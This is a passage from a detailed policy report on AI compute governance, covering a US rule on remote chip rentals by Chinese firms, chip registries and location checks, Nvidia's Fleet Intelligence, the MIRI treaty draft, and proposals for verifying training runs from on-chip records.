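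ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provided about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. Among chips suitable for training the most advanced models, it puts the share at a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Rented chips matter more for frontier training because they tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The newsletter cautions that its figures are illustrative. In April, before it built a new model, it had estimated that remote access provided more than a third of all Chinese AI computing power.

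It then estimates how long the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of computing power, counting clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every ten percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule stops, the delay at the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month. If that relationship holds throughout, stopping half of the rented computing would cause a delay of five to six months. The delay in the quality of Chinese models could be shorter, since companies can learn from their rivals' models or find ways to train with less computing power.

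The result depends heavily on how much of the computing the rule reaches in practice, which explains about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's estimates. That reach depends on how many rentals fall under the rule, how many licences the bureau grants, and how much computing still gets through illegally.

In ChinaTalk's view, the rule covers nearly all the visible rented clusters suitable for frontier work. Epoch AI tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the computing capacity at those sites. This supports Bye's point that a regulator may need to watch only a few owners. But large sites are the easiest to find, so the share of capacity scattered across smaller sites may be higher than these data suggest.

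Licensing policy is harder to predict. ChinaTalk reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security expects about a hundred additional applications a year and will decide them case by case, but has not said what factors it will consider. The bureau recently returned, without acting on them, applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips, which the companies wanted for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Approval would have added about as much computing as China rents in total. But earlier in 2026 the bureau adopted case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and similar chips to China itself, so a Chinese company that loses a rental might obtain some chips directly.

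Illegal supply may be the hardest to estimate. According to ChinaTalk, the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. The investigation has not established guilt, but ChinaTalk regards the case as evidence that Chinese companies already get computing power through intermediaries. If so, those intermediaries would have to pass the KYC checks that the new rule relies on.

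ChinaTalk reports that in early November Oracle had already cancelled a planned five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, after US officials raised concerns. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the lease would have been more than 130 times the new limit, which makes it the kind of contract the rule catches most easily. Several smaller rentals from unconnected providers would be much harder to recognise as parts of one project.

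Jones Day and Holland & Knight described the rule as the bureau issued it on 1 December, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney did so two days later. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the size of the limit and the method of adding up linked sites.

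## Chip registries and location checks: US bills and the MIRI treaty draft

However a developer divides a model, every shard sits on a chip, and every chip has an owner and a location. A chip registry records both. With a complete registry, an official could add up an owner's computing power without knowing how the owner splits its models or how fast the links between its sites are. For the earlier example of one run on three sites, a registry would show 9,000 H100s under one name. In 60 days at 40% of peak speed, these could perform

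9,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This agrees with the company's own total, and the official could calculate it without asking the company.

Like a cloud provider's records, a registry gives only an upper limit on training compute. It also counts chips by owner, so rented chips would appear under the cloud company's name, and officials would still need customer checks to learn who used them. The participants in Covenant-72B would appear as dozens of separate owners, with nothing to show that they were training one model. In the three-site example, Finland, the United States and Japan would have to share their records.

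### A registry with random inspections

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) credits the idea of a mandatory registry to Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, who proposed one in 2023 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or retire chips. Fist and Grunewald combined the registry with random inspections, because owners' reports show only where chips are supposed to be.

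Random sampling lets a small team check a large registry. If a share d of the chips is missing and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips in a registry are missing, 60 random checks give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, they need about 300 checks. These numbers are almost the same for registries of ten thousand and ten million chips. Inspectors who find one missing chip still won't know where the others went.

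The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognise the right chip. US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Inspectors would therefore have to check each chip's electronic identity as well as count machines.

### Two bills in Congress

The United States has no such registry. The monthly shipment reports under the November 2026 export rule come closest, but they cover only some deliveries to five countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would apply to advanced chips sent anywhere abroad.

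*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let officials reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would count.

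The bill therefore leaves the most important choice to the Commerce Department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways of tracking chips under the bill: inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips. The text the committee approved 42–0 does not require tracking technology or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The department could also accept companies' existing security practices and waive some requirements to protect US competitiveness. Depending on these decisions, the law could produce a continuously updated record of chip locations or only occasional inventories.

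Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a site's owner might know when to expect one. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound because the sampling calculation above works only if nobody can prepare for the check.

Even a strict version of the law would record too little to calculate the total compute used in a training run. It would cover only chips sent abroad, not those in the United States, where many of the largest clusters are. It is meant to catch smuggling, so it would not flag a chip that stays with its approved buyer, whatever the buyer does with it.

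The bill is now close to becoming law. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill with minimal changes, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to report illegal exports. Anyone whose original information leads to a successful case would receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have 120 days to open a secure channel for reports and 60 days to start investigating a credible one. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who report violations lawfully. The Senate passed the bill in 2026 and sent it to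 the House of Representatives.

A reward that depends on collected fines works best against companies with assets in the United States. An employee of a foreign shell company might take the same personal risk and receive nothing, because the bureau may be unable to collect the fine.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Brass and Aarne proposed a way to check a chip's location in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). As Rahman summarises it, the method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In outline, it works like this:

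1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
4. It measures the time for the round trip and converts it into a maximum distance.

If t is the time for the round trip and v the speed of the signal, the distance is at most

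d = v × t / 2.

Light travels 300 km per millisecond, so an answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which would reduce the distance to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is the safer one to use as proof, because part of the route may be a radio link, where signals travel at almost the speed of light.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. A chip that responds within 10 milliseconds may be in Malaysia or western Indonesia, but it cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. Busy networks and indirect routes add delay, so they make a chip seem farther away than it is, never nearer. A slow response therefore proves little, since the chip may be in China or may have a poor connection.

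Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance from each one. Officials would need a nearby landmark to tell which side of a border the chip is on, since each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km of uncertainty in fibre. The method also depends on the key staying secret.

A successful location check proves where a chip is, but not what it is computing, who rents it or which other chips are working on the same model. The two Malaysian data centres in the earlier example could pass every check while their shared customer trained a single model on both. To discover that, officials would need other evidence, such as rental contracts or records of what each chip had computed.

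### What Nvidia has deployed

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that customers install on their servers. The program reads operating data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Exame, citing Reuters, reports that the communication time with Nvidia's servers can be used to estimate which country a chip is in. The tool works with the H100's generation and two later ones, but only the later two can prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

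The tool was optional at first, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to stop smuggling. Nvidia has since made it compulsory for some customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, and that it would continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

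The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to the company, or about 1% of the worldwide total based on Epoch AI's count of 15.7 million H100-equivalents. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said when the new duty starts or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. Nvidia presents the tool as a way for customers to verify their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not automatically receive every customer's location data. The tool therefore does not give the government a live register.

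Such a tool could catch cases like a recent one described in *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Bloomberg found servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre, and their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. Location reports from the chips would have revealed the move, but a smuggler has no reason to leave the reporting software running. The warning would more likely come from chips that stopped reporting, and noticing that requires a list of the chips that ought to report, which a registry provides.

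Chips can go silent for innocent reasons, however. Equipment often fails in ordinary use, as it did during Meta's Llama 3 training run, and some owners keep sensitive machines off the internet. Inspectors would have to visit the places where an unusual number of chips had gone silent.

### The MIRI treaty draft

The US bills deal with exports to rivals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers AI much more capable than people a threat to human survival, and has drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building such AI. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets limits on training compute far below those in current laws. The table applies these limits to new training runs as large as those in earlier sections.

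| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Runs of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Orion-100B |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B, Covenant-72B |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 |

To support these limits, the draft would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Owners of larger clusters would have to place them where inspectors could monitor their use, which goes further than the duty to register that Rahman describes. Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold for clusters was about 6,300 times as high as the draft's limit.

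The limit on chips is low enough to make the cap on training hard to reach at any one unmonitored site. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and

10²⁴ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

The same chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so the chip limit does much less to enforce the lower threshold. For runs between the two thresholds, the coalition would depend more on developers asking for approval and on informers.

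To apply the rule, governments would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, data on electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. The draft would also require governments to find old chips, on the grounds that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if new production soon makes old ones a small share of the total. The researchers argue that a voluntary scheme would fail because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

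At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. They would start by checking whether the chips were training a model or running an existing one. The coalition would also work on tamper-resistant devices in the chips, which could reduce the number of inspections and allow more uses.

A fixed limit on chips weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to be 27 times lower after three years to be equally safe, falling from 16 H100s to less than one. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, which is probably its most controversial part.

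The researchers concede that there is no political will for such a treaty and propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures to improve transparency and trust. Some of the chip tracking could be useful without the rest of the treaty. A government that wanted only to enforce the EU or Californian thresholds could set a much higher registration limit and would not need to ban any training or research.

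### How to cover small clusters

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, finds in a simulation that clusters too small to require registration could together exceed the thresholds in the draft and in current laws, though they would cost more than one large cluster. He recommends several remedies and rates most of them by their effectiveness and their burden on people who follow the rules.

| Measure | Effect on companies and other non-state groups | Effect on states | Burden on others |
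|---|---|---|---|
| Registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, since nobody has tried the measures against a hidden training run. He advises against limiting internet speed, which he says would be extremely burdensome, and against monitoring internet traffic, which he expects to reveal very little.

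The MIRI draft defines a cluster only by its speed, but memory limits how large a model a cluster can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman's memory threshold would change this definition, requiring registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB). He estimates that this would raise the cost of secretly training a model at the EU's threshold by about half. It would also spread the work over more sites, giving inspectors and informers more to find.

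Rahman considers the burden low because research workstations with four to eight chips, H100 servers with 640 GB and rendering farms all fall below the threshold. This reasoning is already out of date. Every participant in Covenant-72B needed a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which has about 1,440 GB of memory and the speed of about 18 H100s. A university laboratory with one such server would exceed both limits. Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, which is inconsistent with his own threshold. Registering one server might take little effort, but under the MIRI draft the laboratory would also have to move it to a monitored facility.

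Whistleblower programmes suit training runs spread over many sites because people must buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them might report the run. They also work for chips already in use, since they require no change to the hardware. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward reports of illegal exports, and Rahman proposes a similar programme for unauthorised training. He expects it to have little effect on states, because one government's programme cannot easily reach people working on another government's secret project.

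Rahman points to the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear sites from 2011, up to 18 a year, as a precedent for short-notice inspections. One visit could produce evidence about a whole network. He recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, because a run can continue after losing some of its machines.

He also suggests that authorities audit organisations they suspect of buying chips secretly, but doesn't rate this method. Such audits would probably work best where private companies buy from commercial suppliers, because both sides keep accounts. A government that buys chips for a secret programme can also hide the records.

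### Chips outside the record

Most chips that a registry should cover have already left the factory. Location checks need a secret key and suitable firmware on the chip, and Rahman notes that engineers cannot add them to many of the chips now in use. Those chips will lack location checks for as long as they remain useful. Owners could still register older chips by serial number, and inspectors could look for them, but this takes more work and gives weaker proof. Newer and older chips can also work on the same model, so a registry limited to new chips could show only part of a run.

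The amount of smuggling is disputed. In October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion of its products "a drop in the ocean" next to China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). In a case described by Exame, prosecutors allege that one scheme diverted about $510 million of servers to China in a few weeks of 2025, though this has not been proved in court. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so $510 million would buy at most about 16,000 of them, roughly as many as Meta used for Llama 3. That is a small number compared with all the chips in China, but enough for one serious training run.

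Millions of homes have gaming cards, and a card with 24 GB of memory was enough to take part in Pluralis-8B. A registry that included these cards would collect data on ordinary people for little benefit, since most would never train a large model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. A registry therefore has to leave out consumer hardware, and it would miss more training if networks like Pluralis's grew to the scale that laws regulate.

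### The chipmakers' objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's technical staff privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

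Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than a private conversation because it shows that Nvidia can estimate which country a cooperative customer's chips are in, but it doesn't show that a check would work against an owner trying to defeat it. Scher and colleagues, who favour strict tracking, think owners could probably get around remote checks if inspectors did not already know where the chips were. The association's objection is therefore weak against rough location estimates but stronger against a law that relies on remote checks alone.

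Chip companies also worry about sales. Industry executives say compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups warn that Chinese competitors would gain, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The Information Technology Industry Council, another group that includes Nvidia, says the bills could complicate export policy, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*. Some foreign buyers may well dislike equipment that reports its location to a US company. But the November 2026 export rule already requires many of them to disclose their customers, so location reporting may not deter them much more.

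The bill would also create compliance costs for Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that location signals would be the cheapest of the bill's options. A server can query thousands of chips automatically, which avoids sending inspectors to every site.

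The effect on privacy depends on what the system collects. Fleet Intelligence records how busy chips are and how much power they use, which could reveal a company's plans to a competitor. Checking location alone requires much less data, because the landmark needs only a signature and a delay. Even so, a complete list of who holds AI chips and where would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak secrets and that a government could abuse the power to monitor AI developers, but they consider these dangers smaller than leaving the most advanced AI in the hands of a few people.

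Infobae reports that Foster plans to go further next year and wants to require licences to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects. The Chip Security Act would only help officials find a diverted chip, but a licence requirement would let them stop it from working. Whoever issues the licences could also shut down a foreign data centre that had broken no rule. Nvidia left any such control out of Fleet Intelligence, which Jacobs attributes to customers' fears of a hidden off-switch.

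## Checking a run from records on single chips: Yonadav Shavit's proposal

A chip registry shows how much computing an owner could do, but not whether the owner used the chips to answer customers' questions or to train an undeclared model. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a 2022 DeepMind language model, proposes a way to find out. Each chip would keep small records of the weights it had worked on, and inspectors would compare a sample of these records with the developer's account of its training runs. Governments could use the method to check companies at home and, under a treaty, each other.

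### From a chip's record to a verified run

In outline, the scheme works like this:

1. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The chip stores a hash of the snapshot, which is a short fingerprint computed from it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training code, the settings, the data and full copies of the weights (checkpoints) saved at intervals.
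3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer points to the place in a transcript that explains it. Inspectors hash the saved weights and see whether the result matches.
5. Inspectors recompute randomly chosen segments of the run, from one checkpoint to the next, and see whether they arrive at nearly the same weights.
6. Once they trust the transcript, they check the run against the rule, for example by adding up its compute or testing the model.

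A hash takes up very little space. In Meta's main layout for Llama 3, each chip worked with about 3.2 billion weights, or 6.4 GB at two bytes each. A common type of hash reduces these to 32 bytes, so one snapshot a day for five years would take up about 58 kilobytes. Nobody can turn a hash back into the weights, and changing one weight produces a completely different hash. Hashes also help to distinguish training from ordinary use, because training changes the weights constantly, while a chip that only answers questions holds the same ones for weeks.

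Recomputing a segment rarely reproduces the weights exactly. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends partly on how the developer split the model across chips. Inspectors therefore need only a close match between the saved weights and their own recomputation, though the saved weights must still match the fingerprint exactly.

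The work is manageable even for a large model. Suppose Meta had saved 1,000 checkpoints during the Llama 3 run, about one every hour and a half. At 16 bytes per weight, the checkpoints would take up 6,500 TB, or about 325 disks of 20 TB each. Recomputing one segment would take 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 26 hours on 1,024 H100s. Inspectors could check ten segments with 1% of the original run's compute.

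### What sharding adds

An inspector who samples one of Meta's chips gets a hash of less than 1% of a model. Shavit accepts that a chip can record only its own shard, so the developer has to show where the shard belongs. The transcript might identify it as the third of eight slices of layers 41 to 48 at step 200,000. The inspector then extracts that slice from the saved weights, hashes it, and compares the result with the chip's hash. The hashes will not match if the numbers are in a different order or format, so the transcript must also record the layout and every change to it, including each time a shard moves from a failed chip to a spare.

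Snapshots will rarely coincide with checkpoints, so the developer also has to save the weights each fingerprint was computed from, or be able to recompute them exactly. Ordinary data parallelism makes this easier, because all replicas hold the same weights at any given step. If every chip in the Llama 3 run took its snapshot at the same step, the developer could account for all 16,384 fingerprints with a single 810 GB copy of the model.

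This shortcut doesn't work with DiLoCo because the replicas diverge between synchronisations, so an inspector cannot use weights saved in Finland to check a fingerprint from Texas. Each site has to keep its own checkpoints, and the transcript has to show how the sites combined them. In a run like Covenant-72B, the necessary files would be spread among dozens of owners, some of whom might have left the network before an inspector asked for the files.

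The transcript must also account for each chip's time. A chip could work on a declared model most of the day and on a hidden one at night, so the developer has to explain every snapshot the inspector reads. If a chip spent a tenth of its time on hidden work, 30 snapshots taken at random moments would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of catching it at least once.

Shavit also considers runs split over several data centres. Such a split does not remove the evidence, because each chip keeps its record regardless of where it is or how slow the links between sites are. An unexplained fingerprint at one site is enough to start an investigation, but inspectors would need access to the other sites to work out the size of the hidden run.

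### How many chips to check

The sum for finding missing chips in a registry works here too, except that every chip is where it should be and the inspector is looking for a fingerprint that no transcript explains. If 1% of the chips in a pool took part in an undeclared run, 300 random checks find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If inspectors sampled from all the AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, a run as large as Llama 3's would occupy about 0.1% of them, and inspectors would need to check about 2,900 chips for the same 95% chance of detecting it.

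The sum depends on four assumptions:

- All the chips that could have taken part are in the pool. If the organisers used only unregistered chips, the chance of finding one is zero after 300 checks or 3 million. The third part of Shavit's scheme is therefore to monitor the chip supply chain.
- Inspectors choose at random, and the owner cannot swap a chip or alter its record before they arrive.
- Every chip in the run has a fingerprint from it. If only half do, 300 checks succeed 78% of the time, and inspectors need about 600 to get back to 95%.
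- The developer cannot invent a convincing transcript for the hidden run.

Moving the hidden work between chips does not help the organisers much. A run on 10,000 chips for 60 days needs 600,000 chip-days. Using 60,000 chips for ten days each needs the same number but leaves evidence on six times as many chips. With daily snapshots, each of those chips would hold about ten unexplained fingerprints.

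Spreading a secret run across many colluding owners doesn't hide it either, provided that someone samples all of them. Suppose 100 owners have 10,000 chips each, and each lends 100 to the run. With three checks per owner, inspectors would catch any given owner only 3% of the time, but with all 300 checks they would find the run 95% of the time. But if half of the owners are in a country that refuses inspections, the organisers can avoid the checks by using the chips there.

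### Could a developer invent the transcript?

Computer scientists use the term "proof of learning" for the underlying problem of showing that a particular training process produced a given set of weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes several ways to cheat. For example, a developer could join segments from two different runs and present them as one run. Recomputing would reveal the break only at the join, so inspectors who recompute ten of 1,000 segments have a 1% chance of finding it. They therefore also need tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

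A more ambitious developer could cheat by choosing the starting weights or the order of the training data so that a run that looks legitimate produces the desired model. Choi and colleagues (2023) counter this by requiring the developer to prove that both were random. They also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training text, as happens in real training. These defences held up in limited experiments, but nobody has proved that they would stop every other attack.

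Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model produces its own training data during training, so the developer cannot shuffle the data beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generated the data instead. In a run spread over many sites, the sites that only generate trial answers therefore need transcripts too.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues ask what else could support or replace such records. A verifier has to establish that declared computing was what the developer claims, that it complied with the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden collections of chips. A developer who wants to cheat will evade whichever check is weakest. The researchers therefore propose six "layers", each of which could in principle establish all four points: security features in the chips, taps on the network,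 sensors that measure physical signals such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

The table adds two narrower methods, workload classification and the "fixed set", which the following pages explain.

| Method | New hardware? | Built or tested? | One run on several sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and security features in chips | New firmware; insecure chips may need replacing | Parts exist, but not to the necessary standard | Works if chips at every site have them |
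| Network taps | Yes | No complete system | Works if inspectors can combine data from all declared sites |
| Physical sensors plus recomputation | Sensors and a separate secure cluster | Limited experiments on recomputation | Works, but small gaps at each site can add up |
| Whistleblower programmes | No | Common in other fields | Works; more sites usually mean more staff |
| Interviews | No | Common in other fields | Works if inspectors reach staff at each site |
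| National intelligence | No change to chips | Long established | Depends on what an agency can learn abroad |
| Workload classification | No | Tested with cooperative users | Less accurate across providers |
| Fixed set | Yes, or new firmware | Apparently not | Stops only runs that need fast outside links |

Network taps would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange inside a declared site, and inspectors would compare it with what the declared training run should have produced. Rahman's warning that monitoring internet traffic would reveal little does not apply here, because the owner cooperates and the taps sit next to the chips. The volume of data makes this difficult. At current link speeds, one tap could fill a 1 TB disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds. The most revealing traffic, between chips in the same server, runs over proprietary connections that manufacturers would have to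 redesign. Nobody has worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

Training across distant sites could make part of this easier. In the Streaming DiLoCo test described earlier, two replicas of a one-billion-weight model exchanged 11 TB over the run, so a tap on the link between them could have recorded all of that traffic on a disk or two. The record would be useful only if the developer left the traffic unencrypted or shared the key. It would also not cover what happened inside each site.

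Sensors offer a way to check whether the declared runs account for all of the computing. In one version, inspectors count the hours during which chips were active and compare them with

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × share of peak achieved).

Suppose Meta's 16,384 chips had been active for 90 days, a total of 35.4 million chip-hours. At the speed Meta reported, training Llama 3 would account for 26.4 million of them. The remaining 9 million would be enough for another 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, which is more than the EU's threshold.

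As in the EU's hardware method, the uncertain figure is how close the chips ran to their peak speed. Training Llama 3 would account for 28.1 million chip-hours at 38% of peak speed, the low end of Meta's range, and 24.8 million at 43%, the high end. The difference would be enough to train DeepSeek-V3. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors leave such margins and recommend using sensors where a small amount of hidden computing would not matter much. Measuring each chip's power draw could narrow the margin but requires many more sensors.

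The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and any of them might know that a declaration was false. A government might watch its engineers' phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that all relevant staff regularly visit an office the verifier controls, so that nobody outside could tell which visitor had reported something. This would work less well against a small, loyal team, and automation may reduce the number of people who need to know about a run.

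Decentralised training is a hard case for the whole framework. Baker and colleagues treat chips at many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them, which covers a company like Google but not an open network. They also focus on thousands of AI chips working for months, whereas Covenant-72B used about 195 B200s at a time. They concede that the layers that rely on chips and sensors would fail if thousands of consumer devices could train a dangerous model. Personnel-based methods might still work, because so many people would be involved.

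### Classifying what a customer's chips are doing

Cloud providers could look for AI training without new hardware, using data they already collect on power, network traffic and how busy the chips are. A classifier learns from past examples which patterns indicate training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that such classifiers have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

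That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of a provider's 1,000 customers are training models, and the program misclassifies 5% of them and 5% of the other customers. It would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the other 980, so fewer than a third of the flagged customers would be training models. That is acceptable only if flagged customers are questioned rather than penalized.

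Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and the classifiers become less accurate when a customer spreads a run over several providers. Baker and colleagues treat classification as a supplement, because even a correct label such as "training" does not show which model a customer trained or whether two customers trained parts of the same one.

### Limits built into the chips

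Governments could also restrict what chips can do. Gabriel Kulp and others at RAND proposed the "fixed set" in 2024 as a way to export advanced chips without letting buyers combine them into a supercomputer. A chip would communicate at full speed only with an authorised group of other chips. If the group had 256 members, the buyer could use tensor and pipeline parallelism within it but could not connect a 257th chip at full speed.

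Low-communication training weakens this limit because each group can hold a replica of the model. For a model the size of Llama 3, one set of changes compressed to four bits per weight is about 200 GB. A group could send it over an ordinary 1 Gbit/s connection in 27 minutes, while 500 training steps at Meta's pace take 50 minutes, so the groups could keep training while they exchanged updates.

A fixed set would be much stronger if it also capped outgoing traffic at a low rate. At 10 Mbit/s, the same transfer would take 45 hours, but the set could still send its users about 300,000 tokens of text per second. The cap would have to apply to the whole set, because 256 chips with 10 Mbit/s each could together send more than 2.5 Gbit/s.

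Another approach is to count the operations that each chip performs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and users can access them through the firmware. Petrie has proposed spreading 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which would stop work when a licensed allowance ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, which would monitor everything going in and out of the AI chip.

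Limiting the operations each chip can perform does not limit the total for a sharded run, because a developer can use more chips. Llama 3 needed about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP from each of 16,384 chips, and would have needed half as much from each if there had been twice as many. A licensing office could add up the allowances it had granted to one owner, but if several owners trained a model together, that total would cover only part of the run, which is the same difficulty cloud providers face. Unlike a fingerprint, a count of operations also does not identify the model.

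### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: "currently deployable" (at least a working prototype exists), "near-term" (needs engineering but no basic research), "requires R&D" (plausible but has no prototype) and "speculative" (still only a concept). It rates workload classification as currently deployable where customers cooperate and near-term where they might cheat. It rates metering in the chip as requiring R&D.

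The taxonomy counts cryptographic proof of training and enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms, although a treaty would need them most. Their immaturity affects both Shavit's scheme and the fixed set. The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough chips would have them four years after that. If work had begun when the taxonomy appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then more companies may be able to make advanced chips, and governments would have to persuade all of them to take part.

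Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reply that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access, for example by visiting data centres, though this requires the inspected state's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that a state can use on its own from those that work only if the other state lets inspectors in.

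### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers' most obvious objection is that a transcript contains the weights, data and code, which a competitor would want to steal. Shavit and Baker and colleagues therefore propose recomputing segments on a "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves the building. The cluster can take in a large transcript and might output only "pass" or "fail". Confidential computing could do some of this on the developer's own chips, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The method is less suited to investigations in which inspectors must see one result before deciding what to test next.

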